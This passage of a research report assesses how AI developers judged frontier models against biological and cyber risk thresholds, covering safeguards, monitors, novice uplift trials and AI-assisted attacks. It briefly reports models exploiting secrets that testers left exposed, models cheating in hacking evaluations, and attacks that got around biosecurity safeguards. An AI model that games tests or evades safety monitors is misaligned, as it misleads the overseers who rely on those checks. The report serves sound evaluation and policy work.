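OpenAI ran 34 of the CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the two models' scores differ by only about three runs out of 102. Chance could easily produce a gain in consistency that small. OpenAI did not publish the required score, but if GPT-5.2-Codex failed on this test, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, the required score was somewhere between 87 and 90 percent.

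The improvement on the simulated networks is more convincing. In one exercise, the model worked out without help that a server was running altered software, found a copy of the software, reverse-engineered it and broke into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key technical details. In two other exercises, the model first made progress by using secrets that the testers had exposed by mistake. After OpenAI fixed these mistakes, it solved one of the two as intended.

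In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex had a success rate of 86 percent in network attacks, up from 68 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. The rate for finding and exploiting flaws fell slightly, from 75 to 72 percent, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long planning challenges.

OpenAI still considered passing its three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. In November, it had used the same phrase to explain why a strong model was below the threshold. In February, it reasoned, as one should with a rule-out test, that a model that passes every necessary test might have the dangerous ability, and that this possibility was enough to require safeguards.

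Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex less carefully than the system card did, calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

### What crossing the line cost

Neither company announced a halt to training or a long delay when it first treated a model as above a threshold. The decision mostly meant more engineering and security work for the company and inconvenience for users.

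Anthropic added AI classifiers that read users' messages to Opus 4 and its replies, and block a narrow range of dangerous information. At first they covered only biological weapons. In testing, they moderately increased the computing needed for normal use. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. Employees who want access to the model's weights must get a second person's approval, and limits on outgoing data make the weights harder to steal. At the time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the range the company had predicted.

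For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran two monitors on all traffic. A fast one picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked whether a reply was dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous ones, and about a third of the examples it flagged were harmless. OpenAI also banned suspicious accounts and planned to give vetted biologists a less restricted version. Anthropic offered vetted organizations similar exemptions.

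Once the companies stopped relying on their models' limitations, the safety of each release depended on these measures, which had weaknesses. The British government's institute found seven attacks that could get around OpenAI's biological safeguards in general, and OpenAI patched all seven. Anthropic's paid testers found a small number of potentially effective attacks, and the company identified fixes for them.

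Harmful and defensive hacking look much alike, so OpenAI could not simply block the subject. It gave logged-in users GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced hacking abilities by default but monitored their use. Users who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explained that the company sent suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2 and expected this to affect a very small share of requests.

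### The motive to stay below

Crossing the line had such minor consequences for the companies that they may have had little reason to skew their earlier verdicts. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped saying that their models were below the biological threshold before anyone had proved the claim wrong. OpenAI also applied the safeguards to GPT-5 while describing it as no closer to the threshold than o3, which a company determined to avoid a High rating would be unlikely to do. On this reading, the earlier verdicts were honest judgments about uncertain evidence, and the companies became more cautious as the uncertainty grew.

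The timing suggests a less flattering explanation. Companies had the strongest motive to judge a model below the line before their safeguards were ready, and that is when they made those judgments. Treating a model as High took OpenAI little extra work in July 2025 because it had already spent more than a year on biological safeguards. Doing the same for o3 in April would have required a Safeguards Report and a finding that the new protections were sufficient, either of which might have delayed the release. Similarly, the only model for which Anthropic conceded that it could not rule out the danger was the one it had already decided to protect.

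The second explanation better fits the published record on OpenAI's biology verdicts, because the company's treatment of its models changed much more than their scores did. The hacking verdicts are harder to interpret, because OpenAI had spent months on its cyber safeguards by February 2026, but GPT-5.3-Codex also solved 50% more simulated networks than its predecessor.

Neither explanation requires dishonesty. When an ambiguous result could delay a launch, the people interpreting it may sincerely find the reassuring reading more convincing.

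A company that accepted a serious cost would provide better evidence. Anthropic came closest in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said in a later announcement that models of this class had come to present significant risks. Keeping its most capable model off the general market must have cost Anthropic more than adding a filter would have.

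### The models and frameworks of late 2026

OpenAI has since gone beyond precautionary ratings for hacking. It rated GPT-5.6-Sol High, then announced that it could not rule out Critical for its next model. On September 3, 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, and OpenAI stated outright that it "meets" the threshold.

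OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions and monitoring of its tool use among the new restrictions. OpenAI's 2025 framework required a pause in development at this level, but the highest rating did not prevent a broad release.

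Anthropic sells Mythos Preview's successor in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the version for general use. When its classifiers detect hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic chose Claude Sonnet 5's cyber safeguards by comparing the model with others it had already released. It said the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released.

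Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns making new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judges it to be below CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same two ratings and kept it under ASL-3 protections. So Anthropic still claims that its models are below a threshold, but it is a higher one than before, and the company is again unsure how far below it they are.

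The frameworks changed as well. Google DeepMind added its lower "tracked" levels in April 2026, and Anthropic now publishes risk reports that cover its AI systems as a whole. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to a November report in The Next Web. Without those commitments, Anthropic has less reason to avoid concluding that a model has reached CB-2, but that conclusion would also require less of the company.

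## What has later evidence shown about the models' real abilities?

Researchers have since measured how much 2025 models helped novices, and government testers have tracked how quickly newer models improved. None of this evidence contradicts the published verdicts, even the poorly argued ones. It supports the hacking verdicts fairly well but the biological ones more weakly, because the best biological study had too few successes to settle the question.

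### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Luca Righetti helped the research group Active Site run a trial similar to the virus-making one he had proposed a year earlier. As reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of this kind of laboratory work. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

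The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. None had safety classifiers switched on. The AI group had models that developers had judged to be below their biological thresholds, as well as Opus 4 and GPT-5, which developers were treating as above them.

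The five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed the three middle tasks.

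Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is very imprecise. The 95 percent range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut people's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

The models helped most with growing cells. People with access to the models succeeded about six days sooner and somewhat more often, though the difference in success rate fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86 percent probability that the models helped at all.

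The researchers had designed the trial assuming success rates of 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, much higher than the actual rates. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because the actual rates were low, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even so, the result moderately supports the verdicts on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who could use both models, along with stronger ones, gained little on average, so neither model alone is likely to have helped them much more. The same reasoning applies to the weaker o1-preview and o3-mini. It also suggests that Opus 4 and GPT-5 may actually have been below the threshold, and that their developers were being cautious.

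Anthropic's planning trial offers a rough comparison. The top of the range here is just under the uplift of 2.8 times that the company had considered acceptable in a real-world trial. But Anthropic's figure was for a complete attack, and small gains at separate stages can multiply. If each of five independent stages became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, finishing all five would be 5.4 times as likely. The results here show no sign of such multiplication, since the same analysis put the gain for the three core tasks together at only 1.3 times.

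The results are mixed on OpenAI's 2024 claim that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back. More than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks, which supports the claim. But more than half of those with only the internet learned to grow cells, a skill usually learned from a mentor, which the researchers had expected to be hard. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

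### Tests at a computer

A second group, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without technical backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47, who could program, typically did one coding task each, either with models or without.

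The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, but only 11 percent of participants used it. The study therefore tested models that developers had judged to be below their risk thresholds more directly than the laboratory trial did.

Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, making it roughly 3.4 times as high. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

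The main weakness is that the results on written questions come from only ten people. Some participants also had experience testing AI models or writing prompts for them, which a typical novice would lack. Safeguards probably did little to lower the scores, since about 90 percent of participants with access to models showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for producing a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (range 2.8 to 7.9).

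### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The table shows the percentage of people who completed the laboratory tasks, and average scores in percent on the computer tests.

| Task | Novices with the internet | Novices with models too | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 | Not tested |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3 | 68.8 | Not tested |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
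| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Long-form virology, at a computer | 58.2 | 53.4 | None reported |

Part of the difference arises because success rates cannot exceed 100 percent. When 55 percent of people succeed without a model, even a perfect model can raise the success rate by at most 1.8 times. Odds ratios avoid that ceiling, but the odds ratio for growing cells was also about 1.8, less than half the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found. Most of the difference is therefore probably real and not a result of the ceiling.

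On computer-based tasks, a novice can simply submit the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and that the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. In a laboratory, however, the novice still has to do the work and, when it fails, describe the problem well enough for the model to help.

Another possible reason is that models help novices mainly by finding the right information, which is worth much less to someone who already has it. In the long-form virology test, the researchers gave all participants the published paper that described the key method, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. This explanation is tentative because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

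In the laboratory trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with models placed their first orders sooner than people without them, but they ordered the correct materials no more often. A novice who cannot recognize a wrong sequence may spend days finding out that it does not work.

But some of the models' instructions do work. Cai said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio had confirmed some AI-written protocols in a laboratory, and AISI has done the same. AISI also reported that novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate for novices without a model, so how much the model helped is unclear. Hong and colleagues found no such link between model use and success in growing cells.

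The laboratory trial tests the developers' judgments better than the computer studies do. The biological thresholds concern making a weapon, and those studies do not show that novices could act on the advice they got.

### The skeptics and the reply to them

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that popular fears went beyond the evidence. An attacker has to go from an idea to genetic data, then make a live agent, grow it, test it and release it. Chatbots mainly help with information, which matters most in the early stages. The later stages require equipment, materials and practical skill, and some estimates put the number of people worldwide with the necessary skills and access at only 30,000.

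They also reviewed the experiments that existed at the time. In one, the research organization RAND had 45 people plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a model as well. The plans written with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit from GPT-4 in a study of 100 people. An earlier exercise with students had suggested that models did help, but it had no internet-only group for comparison.

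Those experiments are now out of date as evidence of how much models help by providing information. They used models from before o1-preview, and a small study that finds no significant difference does not rule one out. Novices using 2025 models had about four times the odds of completing written tasks correctly compared with novices without them.

The skeptics' larger argument has held up better. They complained that nobody had studied how access to information affects the later stages of an attack. Hong and colleagues have since studied some of those stages, and the large advantage that models had shown on paper mostly disappeared. The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, so it did not test whether a model would help a real attacker obtain them. Epoch AI's reviewers had warned that people could exaggerate such physical obstacles.

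A real attacker might try harder and for longer than the participants did. They had 156 hours in total, whereas the attacker described in Anthropic's policy has up to a year. They could not study the subject outside the sessions or ask another person for help. They had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

The trial's own data give this reply some support. People with models were further along at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so the difference in how many finished might have been clearer with more time. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. An average is also a poor guide to the few most capable and determined people, who matter most for this risk.

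However, determination alone may not be enough, since the participants who used the models most were not significantly more successful at growing cells. An attacker would also have to work in secret and could not count on a stocked laboratory. These differences make it hard to tell whether the trial understates or overstates the risk, and they are a good reason not to treat results from a single summer as final.

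### How fast the abilities rose

AISI has tested models since 2023 with its own private questions, so its results do not depend on what developers choose to publish. Models first beat PhD biologists on its open-ended biology questions in early 2024 and on laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024, before developers made most of the judgments covered in this report. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than the experts on the biology questions and almost 90 percent higher on troubleshooting. Models also overtook experts in mid-2025 at diagnosing problems from photographs, which is closer to what a beginner in the lab needs.

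Models still struggled to design a complete piece of circular DNA, often because they put the parts in the wrong order. Participants in the laboratory trial had struggled in a similar way.

Models' hacking abilities improved later and much more sharply. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, and two years later the best completed about half. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

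AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

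These estimates are uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it limited how much text a model could process on each task. But the security research firm Lyptus Research estimated a similar rate, a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

At AISI's February rate, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete would have roughly quadrupled in the ten months between o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's new verdict on cybersecurity therefore matched a real change in ability, unlike its new verdict on biology.

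AISI's simulated company network is the best check on developers' early judgments of their models' hacking abilities. An attack on it has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

AISI had also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.3-Codex on this network, and neither completed the whole attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed less computation than the later models, which may have limited its progress. But GPT-5.3-Codex failed even though nobody was defending the network, so o3 almost certainly could not have completed the attack either.

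The tests could still have underestimated the models of early 2025. When AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, the model's score on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The tests could also have overestimated the models, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Neither problem seems large enough to close a gap of a year's progress.

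### Attackers begin to use the models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had run an espionage campaign largely with one of its models. The case shows that attackers were willing to hand much of the work to a model. Anthropic had released several models stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by then, so the campaign leaves open what the earlier model could have done for them.

A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the number of software flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Reports can evidently lag behind attacks, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that attackers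 are not using a model.

The attackers used software that lets AI models run hacking tools, together with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. The agency thought the tools let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly, but also made them easy to detect, and that ordinary security measures would have stopped nearly everything it had seen.

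American agencies described much the same thing. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on December 5, describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. (A presidential order requires the bureau to call AI "super intelligence".) The federal cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

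Attacks that are cheaper and easier to repeat are the kind of harm OpenAI's High threshold describes. But these attacks came about a year and a half after o3, when the attackers had much better models to choose from. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

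The timing of large-scale attacks is weak evidence for the developers' early judgments. If o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had removed a major obstacle to such attacks, some increase might have been visible in 2025. But criminals need time to build tools around a model, and both models were available mainly through their developers, who could watch for misuse and close accounts.

### The verdicts, threshold by threshold

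In the table, "supported" means that later evidence makes the verdict more likely to be right without settling it.

| Threshold | Models judged below it | Status of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, helping novices make known biological threats | o1-preview, o3-mini, deep research, o3 | Supported by the laboratory trial, which could have missed a doubling of the odds |
| OpenAI High until April 2025, helping experts develop novel threats | o1-preview, o3-mini, deep research | Untested |
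| Anthropic's weapons threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Supported for biology, untested for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Google's critical level for CBRN weapons | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Supported for biology, untested for the rest |
| OpenAI High, automating whole cyberattacks | o3-mini, deep research, o3 | Confirmed, as far as simulated networks can show |
| OpenAI High, automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws | o3 | Untested |
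| Google's critical level for automating attacks on weakly defended organizations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Supported, because stronger models later failed to complete such an attack |
| Google's critical level for making high-impact attacks ten times cheaper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untested |

Researchers could still test some of these verdicts. For instance, they could time skilled hackers working with and without Gemini 2.5 Pro and calculate how much money it saved them. AISI's finding about expert-level tasks is little help in judging o3's ability to find and exploit flaws, because the first successes on those tasks date from April 2025 or later and OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

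The judgments about biological risk are harder to check, because a laboratory trial would need several hundred people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from about 6 percent to 12 percent.
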